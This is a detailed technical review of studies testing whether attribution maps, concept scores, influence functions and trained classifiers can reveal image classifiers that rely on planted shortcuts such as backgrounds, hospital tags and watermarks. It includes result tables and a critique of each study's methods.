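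### Noticing the background without rejecting the model

Participants disagreed widely about the shortcut model, although with each of the three methods, most said their reason was that the map did not highlight the part they expected. Adebayo and colleagues infer that a method that can reveal a shortcut might still not lead to reliable decisions.

In the abstract they go further, stating that participants "fail to identify defective models using attributions". This is too strong for gradient maps and SmoothGrad, where a median of 2 means that at least half of the ratings were 1 or 2, which reject the model, though not always firmly. The statement is fair for integrated gradients, but people were also lukewarm about the normal model when shown those maps, so the problem may be that the maps were hard to read.

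The study doesn't establish why people who noticed something odd held back. Some may have blamed the map. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns that users may judge a map to be bad when it correctly highlights a shortcut, because they expected a different one. The instructions explained that the map shows what the model relied on, but participants could still have doubted it. Others may have believed the map and decided that the model was good enough to sell, since it presumably got the breeds right and nobody had said what kind of photographs the customers would use. A sharper map would not have changed their minds.

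Participants also may not have known that a background can be a shortcut. In a later study with 200 people, Adebayo and colleagues warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. In his thesis, Adebayo considered the maps effective only for shortcuts that the reader already knows about, a narrower claim than the 2020 finding.

### Defects that produce wrong labels

The participants also rated three other models. One was trained on completely random labels, one had the training of its last layer erased, and one was a normal model shown photographs of breeds it had never seen. People rejected all three more firmly than the shortcut model, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The methods did not differ significantly for the model with the erased layer (p = 0.085) or for the unseen breeds (p = 0.109).

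For the random labels, the paper gives medians of 1 for gradient maps, 2 for SmoothGrad and 1 for integrated gradients. A median of 2 on this scale requires a mean of at least 1.5, so the SmoothGrad median can't be right if its reported mean of 1.31 is correct. The medians for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients may have been swapped, but the rejection is clear either way.

From these results, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely primarily on the predictions, even when they have maps. But anyone who can recognise a beagle can see that a model is broken when it labels a beagle a pug, without studying a map. A reviewer of the paper suggested showing only correct predictions. As the reviewer also pointed out, participants apparently could choose only one reason for their answer, so anyone who used both the labels and the map had to leave one out. This made the predictions look even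 more dominant as a reason.

The shortcut model comes close to that suggestion, and most people cited the map for that model. The study therefore shows that people use wrong labels when they see them, but it gives little reason to think that they ignore maps when the labels look fine. Adebayo and colleagues note that the result might depend on the choice of dog breeds, and people might behave differently in a task where they can't check the predictions themselves. Reading a radiograph would be such a task for most people.

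Relying on the labels was also sensible, because the maps contained little information about some of these defects. In a separate measurement, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in the bird and dog data, then compared the maps for a training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. The maps were similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99, so even a careful reader would struggle to find a mislabelled image that way.

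### When attention to the background is not a fault

In the bird and dog experiment, heat on the background is the right answer because the researchers made the background decisive. With an ordinary model, many people take such heat as a sign of a shortcut. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, argue that this inference is unsafe. They generated six synthetic datasets of traffic signs, which differ only in whether the background correlates with the sign and in how much the camera view varies. On each dataset they trained three kinds of network, and then measured the share of positive attribution that falls on the sign:

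$$\text{pixel ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{sign}} \max(M_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(M_i, 0)}.$$

The table shows the results for networks trained on frontal views. All of the test images had correlated backgrounds.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, uncorrelated training | Kernel SHAP, correlated training | Grad-CAM, uncorrelated training | Grad-CAM, correlated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
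| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

Training with correlated backgrounds usually shifted a little attribution from the sign to the background. With Kernel SHAP, the shift was at most 2.6 percentage points in any dataset, while the difference between ResNet-50 and the ConvNeXt networks was several times as large. An auditor with only one network could not tell from its pixel ratio whether it had been trained with correlated backgrounds.

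Even for networks trained on uncorrelated backgrounds, which carried no information about the label, between 26% and 36% of the positive Kernel SHAP attribution fell outside the sign. Reading that as evidence of a shortcut would be a false alarm. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that the networks need the background to make out the sign's outline. In support, they found that the share of attribution on the sign was 3 to 8 percentage points higher for networks trained on signs of only one shape. But those networks also had fewer signs to tell apart, so the easier task could also explain the difference.

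The second part of their argument is that using the background can help. Networks trained on correlated backgrounds were more accurate on correlated test images, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (permutation test, p = 0.0001). But the gain was at most 0.04 percentage points, with all accuracies above 99%. On uncorrelated test images, the same networks did worse than their counterparts by up to 0.08 points. They had clearly learned to recognize the signs and used the background very little, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about models like the bird and dog network, for which a background is enough.

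Older work on photographs shows larger effects in both directions. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%, and backgrounds from the wrong class led models to misclassify objects. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, compared 32 networks and found that backgrounds had more influence on the more powerful ones. Those networks were also better at classifying the object after the researchers removed or replaced its background, which suggests that a network can use a background without depending on it.

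*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) takes the opposite view from Sielemann's group and trains classifiers to disregard backgrounds, because the correlation between background and label often fails at test time. The method assumes that the foreground alone determines the label. This is clearly true of dog breeds, and a classifier that needs a canyon in the background to recognise a beagle will fail on most photos taken in homes. For traffic signs, Sielemann and colleagues would decide whether a classifier should use the background based on where the system will operate, which no attribution map can show. Testing the model on objects with swapped backgrounds would at least measure how much accuracy it loses when the correlation breaks.

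## Hospital tags, stripes and blur that reviewers were not told about

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted smaller and fainter cues than a canyon behind a beagle, and they warned only one of two groups of reviewers that a shortcut might be present. The cues were the "MGH" tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a slight background blur that left the hand, knee or dog sharp. They call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible. Because the researchers chose where to put each cue, they could draw an ideal attribution map for all three.

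The researchers used three datasets: 12,282 training radiographs of children's hands from a 2017 competition, sorted into the five stages of growth; 5,778 training radiographs of knees, graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, a cue accompanied only one class, such as pre-puberty for the hands. They trained a small network and a ResNet-50 five times each, from different random starting points.

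The study required a spurious score above 0.85 for shortcut models and below 0.1 for clean ones, so it compares almost complete reliance on the planted shortcut with almost none. A network that changes its answer for a third of the tagged images fits neither group, though an auditor would surely want to know about it. A clean model could also rely on another shortcut already in the radiographs.

### Four comparisons between maps

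Let $x^{+}$ be an image with the cue, $x^{-}$ the same image without it, and $G$ the ideal map, which highlights only the cue. If $E_{\text{short}}$ and $E_{\text{clean}}$ are the maps of a shortcut model and a clean model, the four measures are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{K-SSD} &= \text{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{short}}(x^{+}),\; G\big)\\
\text{CCM} &= \text{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{short}}(x^{-}),\; E_{\text{clean}}(x^{-})\big)\\
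\text{FAM} &= \text{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{clean}}(x^{+}),\; E_{\text{short}}(x^{+})\big)\\
\text{FAM-GT} &= \text{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{clean}}(x^{+}),\; G\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

K-SSD, the known-signal measure, should be high. The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) and the two false alarm measures (FAM and FAM-GT) should be low. The table gives the averages for the tag.

| Tag | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
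|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Hands, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hands, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, K-SSD | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, CCM | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Knees, FAM | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Knees, FAM-GT | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, K-SSD | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
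| Dogs, CCM | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Dogs, FAM | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, FAM-GT | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the K-SSD rows that the maps highlight a visible cue when the image contains it. The scores support this for the hands and dogs, but on the knees three of the four methods barely reach moderate similarity or fall slightly short. The scores also don't measure how easily a person would see the tag on the map, and the researchers found the maps for the hand radiographs "quite faint".

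### Guided backpropagation and false alarms

Guided backpropagation has the highest K-SSD on all three datasets, and also the highest FAM and FAM-GT. On the knee and dog datasets, its maps of a clean model are closer to the ideal tag-only map than the other methods' maps of a model that relies on the tag. Someone who tested it only on shortcut models would think it was the best of the four methods.

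The likely reason is that guided backpropagation draws the sharp outlines of the letters whether or not the model uses them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had already found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly change when random weights replace the trained ones in the upper layers. Adebayo's thesis cites a mathematical explanation for such methods. Their backward pass multiplies many matrices, and the product converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns almost any signal from the upper layers into the same pattern, only stronger or weaker.

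An auditor needs to know how much a map changes when the model's reliance on the tag changes. Subtracting FAM-GT from K-SSD gives a rough estimate of that change in the map, because both compare a map of a tagged image with the same ideal map.

| K-SSD minus FAM-GT | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
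| Knees | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Dogs | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

By this calculation, guided backpropagation does at least as well as the other methods, and better on the knees and dogs. Its maps can still differ between two models because separate training also changes the lower layers, and a network may well detect a tag there. But all the differences are small. On the dogs, the gradient maps of clean models are even slightly closer to the tag-only map than those of models that rely on the tag. An auditor with a single dog classifier could therefore learn almost nothing about whether it relies on the tag from seeing the tag highlighted.

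SSIM may exaggerate how alike some of these maps are. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the integrated gradients map still looked remarkably like the original after the model's weights were randomized, although the rank correlation between their signed pixel values had dropped to zero. But reviewers also judge by appearance, so a measure that scores two such maps as similar may be fairly realistic.

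FAM is higher than CCM in 11 of the 12 comparisons for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues infer that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to reveal a defective model when the cue is absent. The comparison is not quite fair, because only FAM uses tagged images. If both maps trace the tag's letters, that alone makes them more similar. FAM-GT is better evidence of false alarms, since it compares the clean model's map directly with the map that would indicate a defect.

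### Maps of a blur

The appendix gives three of the four measures for the blurred background.

| Blur | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Hands, CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Hands, FAM | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Knees, K-SSD | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Knees, CCM | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
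| Knees, FAM | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Dogs, K-SSD | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Dogs, CCM | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Dogs, FAM | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

No method reaches a K-SSD above 0.35, so the maps hardly resemble the ideal one even though the models rely on the blur. The size of the target probably doesn't fully explain these low scores. In the bird and dog experiment, the same four methods scored 0.58 to 0.70 against a plain mask of the background, although that experiment used different images and a different network.

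The ideal map for blur may itself be partly wrong. Blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so no single pixel carries it. The network may detect it from the border where a sharp hand meets a soft background, or from a few places where fine grain would normally appear but is missing. A faithful map would then highlight those places and score low for leaving the rest of the background dark. A low score therefore can't show whether the attribution map or the ideal map is wrong.

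For the blur, a high FAM means that a reviewer would miss the shortcut, not that they would falsely suspect a clean model. The shortcut models' maps don't highlight the blur, so similar maps from a clean model won't lead a reviewer to suspect it. FAM measures false alarms only when K-SSD is high enough for the shortcut model's map to reveal the shortcut.

Even if a perfect map highlighted only the background, the reviewer would still have to notice that the background was blurred, which could be hard because much of a radiograph's background is plain and dark. She might instead conclude that the map was broken.

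Some other tables in the appendix are hard to reconcile with these results. They give the same four methods scores of 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 for the blur on the hand radiographs, under a label that the paper never defines. If the label means K-SSD, these scores contradict the table above. Four standard errors in the corresponding table for the stripes are identical to four in an unrelated table about pictures of clothing in Adebayo's thesis, so some entries may be left over from a draft. The properly labelled table agrees with the paper's text, so it is the safer guide. The paper reports similar findings for the stripes and the tag, but there is no properly labelled table to check the stripe findings against.

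### When the cue is absent

The paper's main claim is about unknown cues, and its numerical evidence for that claim is CCM. For the tag, CCM is 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation, so the maps of shortcut and clean models look much alike. With the other three methods, it is only 0.32 to 0.42. By the paper's own rule of thumb, that is weak similarity or barely more, so the two models' maps look quite different. Yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude from CCM that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag.

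The low scores could still fit their conclusion if the maps of two clean models also have an SSIM of only about 0.35 with each other. The researchers could have checked this because they had five models of each kind, but the paper and its appendix report only averages over the five.

Other medical studies suggest that clean models may differ this much. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* trained networks to recognise glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, training each architecture five times on different parts of the data. The median correlations between the resulting maps were generally between 0 and 0.25 for two of the four architectures, and higher for the other two. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* ran training five times on chest X-rays, changing only the random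 starting weights, and the overlap between the maps' peaks and the regions that experts had marked varied substantially. Neither study used SSIM to compare clean models, so they make the explanation plausible but don't provide the missing figure.

The rule of thumb for SSIM is also unreliable across different kinds of image. Adebayo's thesis reports that, in the earlier test with pictures of clothing, maps from the clothing network and from networks trained for other tasks had an SSIM of 0.57 to 0.70 for gradient maps and 0.67 to 0.70 for integrated gradients. They were more alike than the maps of a clean and a shortcut model for the same hands, probably because the clothing pictures have large plain areas that are dark in every map. Judging whether a score of 0.35 is high or low therefore requires a comparison on the same images.

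CCM also assumes that a reviewer can compare the suspicious model with a clean one. A real auditor usually has only one model, so its maps would have to look wrong without a comparison. There is little reason to expect that, because a model that uses the tag to recognise pre-puberty still has to tell the other four stages apart by the bones, and its maps for untagged hands could highlight sensible joints. This is a better argument for the paper's conclusion than the CCM figures, which are even lower for the blur than for the tag in 10 of 12 cases, although the researchers consider the blur the hardest cue to detect.

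### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't score pixels. The first, called TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as hospital tags, and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images by their activations in one layer of the network. The weights of that classifier form a vector $v$, which points in the direction of "more tag". For an image $x$ with activations $h(x)$, the sensitivity of the score $S_k$ for class $k$ is

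$$\nabla_h S_k\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v.$$

A positive value means a little more of the concept would raise the class score. TCAV usually reports the share of a class's images that have a positive value.

For the hands, a radiologist labelled six ordinary medical concepts, including the wrist and several finger joints, with 325 images each. The researchers trained the linear classifiers 100 times and compared the distributions of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, and it gave no false positives on clean models. It did not detect the blur, even when they tested for it. The scores for the ordinary medical concepts didn't differ significantly between shortcut and clean models, so someone who didn't think to test for the tag would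 have had no warning.

A variant called ACE tries to remove this limitation by cutting images into segments and using those as concepts. But it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The second alternative ranks the training images by their influence on a single prediction. For a training image $z_i$ and a test image $z_t$, the influence function is

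$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It estimates how the loss on the test image would change if the training image counted for slightly more. Inverting $H$ is impractical for a large network, so the researchers calculated the influence in a simpler linear model that imitates the network. The outputs of the two had a correlation of 0.87.

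If the test image has a tag, the training images ranked most influential include more tagged ones for a shortcut model than for a clean model. This helps someone who already suspects the tag but can mislead anyone else, because a common check on such rankings counts how many of the top images share the test image's class. All tagged training images are in the pre-puberty class, so this count rises and the shortcut model looks better than the clean one.

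The researchers scored the attribution maps by SSIM but used significance tests for the other two kinds of explanation, so the results for the three kinds are hard to compare. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) find serious weaknesses in the existing evaluation.

### Two hundred reviewers, with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people for their human study. About half had trained a machine learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. As in the researchers' earlier rating study, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the predictions.

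The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a result that the paper counts as statistically significant.

| | Clean model, blinded | Clean model, informed | Shortcut model, blinded | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4\* | 4\* | 3\* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4\* | 3 | 3\* | 2\* |
| Influence functions | 3\* | 3 | 3\* | 3 |
| Control | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In every blinded group, the median rating of the shortcut model was at or above the middle of the scale. Among the informed participants, only those given TCAV rejected it. The paper concludes that none of the explanations is effective for reviewers who don't know the cue.

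That conclusion is right if "effective" means that a typical reviewer rejects the model, but the explanations did lower blinded reviewers' ratings of the shortcut model. Its median rating was 4 among those who saw only predictions and 3 with each of the three explanations. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the clean model's median stayed at 4, so these explanations lowered the median only for the model with the shortcut. With influence functions, both models got a 3, and the explanation seems to have made reviewers more sceptical in general. An auditor who investigated every lukewarm rating would get some help from SmoothGrad and TCAV.

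The warning had less effect than one might expect. SmoothGrad users gave the two models median ratings of 4 and 3 with or without it. With TCAV, the medians fell from 4 and 3 to 3 and 2, so the difference between the models stayed the same. This makes the one success in the table less impressive, since the warning also lowered the clean model's median by a point. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, though, and could hide a real improvement.

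The informed control group gave the shortcut model a higher median rating than the clean one, 4 against 3. They knew that shortcuts were possible but had only the predictions to judge by. The shortcut model's predictions may have been more accurate, which would lead a reviewer who judges by correct breeds to prefer it. In the earlier study, according to Adebayo's thesis, the shortcut model was right on 99.1% of images with the planted backgrounds, while the normal model was right on 91.0% of ordinary photographs.

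The maps themselves may explain why SmoothGrad failed in the informed group. The K-SSD for the tag on the dogs was high, at 0.76, but the clean dog models' SmoothGrad maps resembled the tag-only map almost as closely, with a score of 0.73. If participants saw maps like these, even a careful reader could hardly have told the two models apart. TCAV at least gives a named cue its own score, which is easier to interpret than highlighting around some letters. The published medians don't separate the tag, the stripes and the blur, so we can't check whether people did better on the cues that the maps showed more clearly.

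### Heat at the edge of a chest X-ray

In real medical data, it is possible that nobody can identify the cue, even after seeing it on a map. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) used no planted cues. The researchers used 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest and trained networks to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. They then removed the lungs from the images, either by cutting along their outline or by cutting out a rectangle around them.

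They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained and tested without the rectangle around the lungs still reached at least 0.74 for every condition, with the lowest score for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray direction reached 0.60 for pneumonia. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole images did better on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs.

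A radiology resident with five years of experience looked at some images of the same kinds. He found only 2 of the 35 cases of the conditions in the images without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are missing. So the networks were very probably using something that a doctor would not, although strangely masked images can also change how a network behaves.

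The researchers then computed maps with SHAP, which covers up segments of the image and divides the resulting change in the prediction among them. On some whole images, the maps for an enlarged heart highlighted a pacemaker. A reader can easily understand this, because patients with heart disease often have pacemakers, and can test the explanation by comparing patients with and without one. On images without lungs, the maps highlighted places at the edge of the picture, far from the heart, for no reason the researchers could see.

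The maps alone can't show that the network uses those edges, though the masking results make it more likely. A reviewer who can't name the cue also can't collect examples of it for TCAV. Sourget and colleagues add that explanations of single images may miss a cue spread over the whole picture, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

Their second dataset shows that a shortcut could lie in the same part of an image as the real signs of disease. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the disc with the small hollow inside it. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Networks trained on images of the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78. This rose to a perfect 1.0 when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the images of only one of the two groups, healthy or diseased, so the networks were evidently sensitive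 to size. The SHAP maps highlighted the disc, as they would for a network that had learned the real signs of glaucoma.

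## Differences between maps that a trained classifier can find

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues did not establish how much the maps of two clean models differ, or whether the maps that did not help its reviewers contained any usable evidence. Cardozo and colleagues addressed both questions by replacing the reviewer with a classifier trained to tell whether an explanation came from a shortcut model or a clean one. They call the classifier's accuracy the Explainer Divergence Score (EDS).

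The images came from two computer-generated collections: dSprites, with flat white shapes on black, and 3dshapes, with solid objects in a coloured room. The models had to name the shape. In training, one class carried the planted cue, which was a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe near the left edge, or random noise over the whole picture. For each cue, the procedure has five steps:

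1. Divide the images into 80% for training the models, 14% for training the classifier and 6% for the final test.
2. Train 100 shortcut models and 100 clean models from different random starting weights.
3. Take 70 models of each kind. Pair each image in the 14% with a randomly selected model, compute the explanation, and label it "shortcut" or "clean".
4. Train the classifier to predict this label from the explanation.
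5. Compute explanations for the last 6% of the images with the remaining 30 models of each kind, and count how often the classifier is right.

The classifier has never seen the 60 models in the last step, so to succeed it has to find a difference that holds across training runs rather than memorise the quirks of individual networks. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The score has its roots in information theory. If $X_0$ and $X_1$ are the distributions of explanations from clean and shortcut models, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

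$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{JS}(X_0, X_1).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, because actual classifiers seldom get close to the lowest possible loss. A high accuracy shows that the explanations contain information about the kind of model, but an accuracy of 0.5 could also mean that the classifier was too weak to find it.

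### Heatmaps from integrated gradients

Cardozo and colleagues used integrated gradients for all the heatmaps. In the table, the "affected" class is the one that carried the cue in training.

| Images and cue | Overall | Affected class, cue present | Other classes, cue present | Affected class, no cue | Other classes, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.902 | 0.916 | 0.837 | 0.590 |
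| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.958 | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.689 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.682 | 0.857 | 0.610 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 1.00 | 0.984 |

The most surprising results are in the last column, which covers images that have no cue and belong to classes that never carried it in training. There is no obvious reason for the two kinds of model to treat these images differently, yet the classifier did somewhat better than chance on dSprites and was almost always right on 3dshapes.

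Part of the gap between the two collections may come from the black background of dSprites. If the baseline was also black, integrated gradients would have given every background pixel a score of zero, leaving the classifier only the scores on the shape and any visible cue. The coloured rooms of 3dshapes fill the whole image, so the classifier could use scores from all of it.

The study also scored influential training images and a method that extracts concepts, such as the shape or the presence of the cue, from the model's activations. Influential images did better than heatmaps on dSprites (0.795 to 0.887 overall) but much worse on 3dshapes (0.675 to 0.867). Concepts did worst in most comparisons. Cardozo and colleagues state that every explanation beat 0.5 for every kind of image. This is slightly too strong, because one concept score is 0.532 and they report only that the 95% confidence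 intervals are within 0.04 either way, so that score's interval could include 0.5.

### A random explainer that looks excellent

Cardozo and colleagues object that the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. To demonstrate this, they drew artificial heatmaps for a task with hearts, ovals and a planted stripe. The "ideal" maps highlight the stripe, or the place where it would be, whenever a shortcut model would use it. Otherwise, they highlight the shape. The "noisy" maps add random noise to the ideal maps, and the "random" maps contain only noise.

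| Artificial heatmaps | EDS | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Noisy | 0.702 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Maps of random noise score 0.965 on K-SSD, where a high score is good. On CCM and FAM, where a low score is good, the ideal maps do almost as badly as the random ones. Only the EDS clearly shows that the random maps are useless.

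These figures are hard to square with the SSIM values in the study they criticise. Adebayo and colleagues found that two images of random noise had an SSIM below 0.00023. The difference may come from a software setting. For each patch of two images $a$ and $b$, SSIM is

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The constants $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$ depend on $L$, the range of pixel values that the software assumes. If the maps run from 0 to 1 but the software assumes 0 to 255, $C_2$ is about 58.5 and swamps the variances. Two unrelated maps of evenly distributed noise would then score about 0.997, very close to the 0.996 in the table. This is a guess about the cause, but the random explainer is in any case weak evidence against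 the scores that Adebayo and colleagues published, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.88.

The EDS does have two advantages over those measures. It accounts for variation between training runs, and a classifier's accuracy has the same meaning for every kind of explanation.

### What the classifier may have noticed

On 3dshapes, the real heatmaps scored higher than the ideal ones did in the artificial test. On images from the unaffected class that lacked the cue, the ideal maps scored 0.492. They could do no better by design, because both kinds of model should highlight the shape. Real maps from 3dshapes scored at least 0.984 on such images, so the classifier must have used some difference other than heat on the cue.

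Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut changes the features that a model extracts even for unrelated classes. That would be a symptom of the shortcut that an auditor could use. But the difference might instead be a side effect of training on altered images. For example, a network that has seen noise on a third of its training images may develop different filters from one trained only on clean images, whether or not it uses the noise to classify anything.

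A third group of models, trained on data with the cue planted equally often in every class, could separate these explanations. These models would see the same alterations but have no reason to rely on them, so if the classifier labelled their maps "shortcut", it would be detecting the altered data. The paper does not make clear whether its clean models were already of this kind. According to its overview, they were trained on a clean dataset, but according to a later passage, they learned to ignore the cue. The training details are in a supplement.

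The classifier could also identify a shortcut model from the sum of an integrated gradients map, which depends only on the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. If the classifier received the maps without rescaling, it could have learned that shortcut models tend to be more or less confident on certain images. An auditor could get the same information from the model's outputs, without a map.

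### Nobody asked people to look

In their abstract, Cardozo and colleagues describe the information as "often imperceptible to human users", but they did not test any human users. They based the claim on their own inspection of the maps, particularly maps of 3dshapes images that came from unaffected classes and did not contain the cue, where they saw no obvious signal.

Their impression deserves some weight, since they knew which maps came from shortcut models and still could not point to a difference. But they don't report trying to sort the maps with the labels hidden. The classifier was also trained on labelled maps of 140 models, an advantage that the 200 reviewers in the study by Adebayo and colleagues lacked. People might learn something from such practice too.

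In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) gave people and programs the same kind of training, but with tables of personal data instead of images. In one task, the researchers planted a defect in the data by replacing the age of 10% of the people earning more than $50,000 with the average age, 38. Participants had to judge whether a model had been trained on the altered data. They practised on 15 examples with feedback and then answered 15 more without it. Each example included explanations of the model's predictions for 1,000 people, which participants saw as scatter plots. Twenty participants saw each kind of explanation.

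| Explanation | Program (% correct) | People (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| Generalised additive model | 100 | 64.4 |
| LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| Predictions only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, which makes it simple enough to serve as its own explanation. People did significantly better with it and with SHAP than with LIME or the predictions alone. These two explanations were also the most informative for the program, but people extracted much less from them than the program did.

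Lack of practice probably isn't the whole reason. In another task, the program and people had to judge whether raising one feature would raise the model's prediction. With LIME, the program got 92.9% right after four training examples, while people averaged 69.4% after 15. Many of them worked out how to use the explanation, but others never did. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a program's accuracy as a measure of how useful an explanation is to a person. With an EDS of 1.00 on 3dshapes, people could therefore do quite well or no better than chance.

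### The price of a labelled training set

An auditor can't simply use the trained classifier instead of inspecting the maps herself. To build one, she would need many models that she already knows to be shortcut or clean, and Cardozo and colleagues trained 200 for each cue. The only practical way to get them is to plant a cue, which means choosing it in advance. In these experiments, the cue is "unknown" only in that the classifier isn't given its location. The reported scores also don't show whether a classifier trained on squares would recognise a model that relies on a stripe, and an auditor looking for a truly unknown shortcut would need the classifier to generalise in this way.

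Accuracy also combines missed shortcuts with false alarms. A classifier that misses 20% of the models with a shortcut and wrongly flags 20% of those without one has an accuracy of 0.8. If 10% of the models have a shortcut, only 31% of the models it flags from a single map will have one. Using many maps from each model might help, but only if the classifier doesn't make the same mistake on all of them.

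### Chest X-rays with a symbol for each condition

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) compared maps from shortcut-trained and normally trained networks on more realistic images. They gave each of five chest conditions its own symbol and added the symbols to X-rays as watermarks. In the shortcut training data, 81% of the X-rays had the symbols for all the patient's conditions, 9% had the symbols for all the conditions the patient did not have, and 10% had no symbols.

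They trained two kinds of network on the original X-rays and on the watermarked ones. The first, which they call the CNN, learned directly from the five labels. The second, CLIP, used the same image architecture but learned to match each X-ray with the radiologist's written report. To classify an X-ray with CLIP, they measured how close it was, for each condition, to the average of 50 reports that mentioned only that condition. The table gives the average AUC on 234 test X-rays, before any further training.

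| Network | No symbols | Symbol on patients with the condition | Symbol on patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, normal training | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| CNN, shortcut training | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP, normal training | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| CLIP, shortcut training | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |

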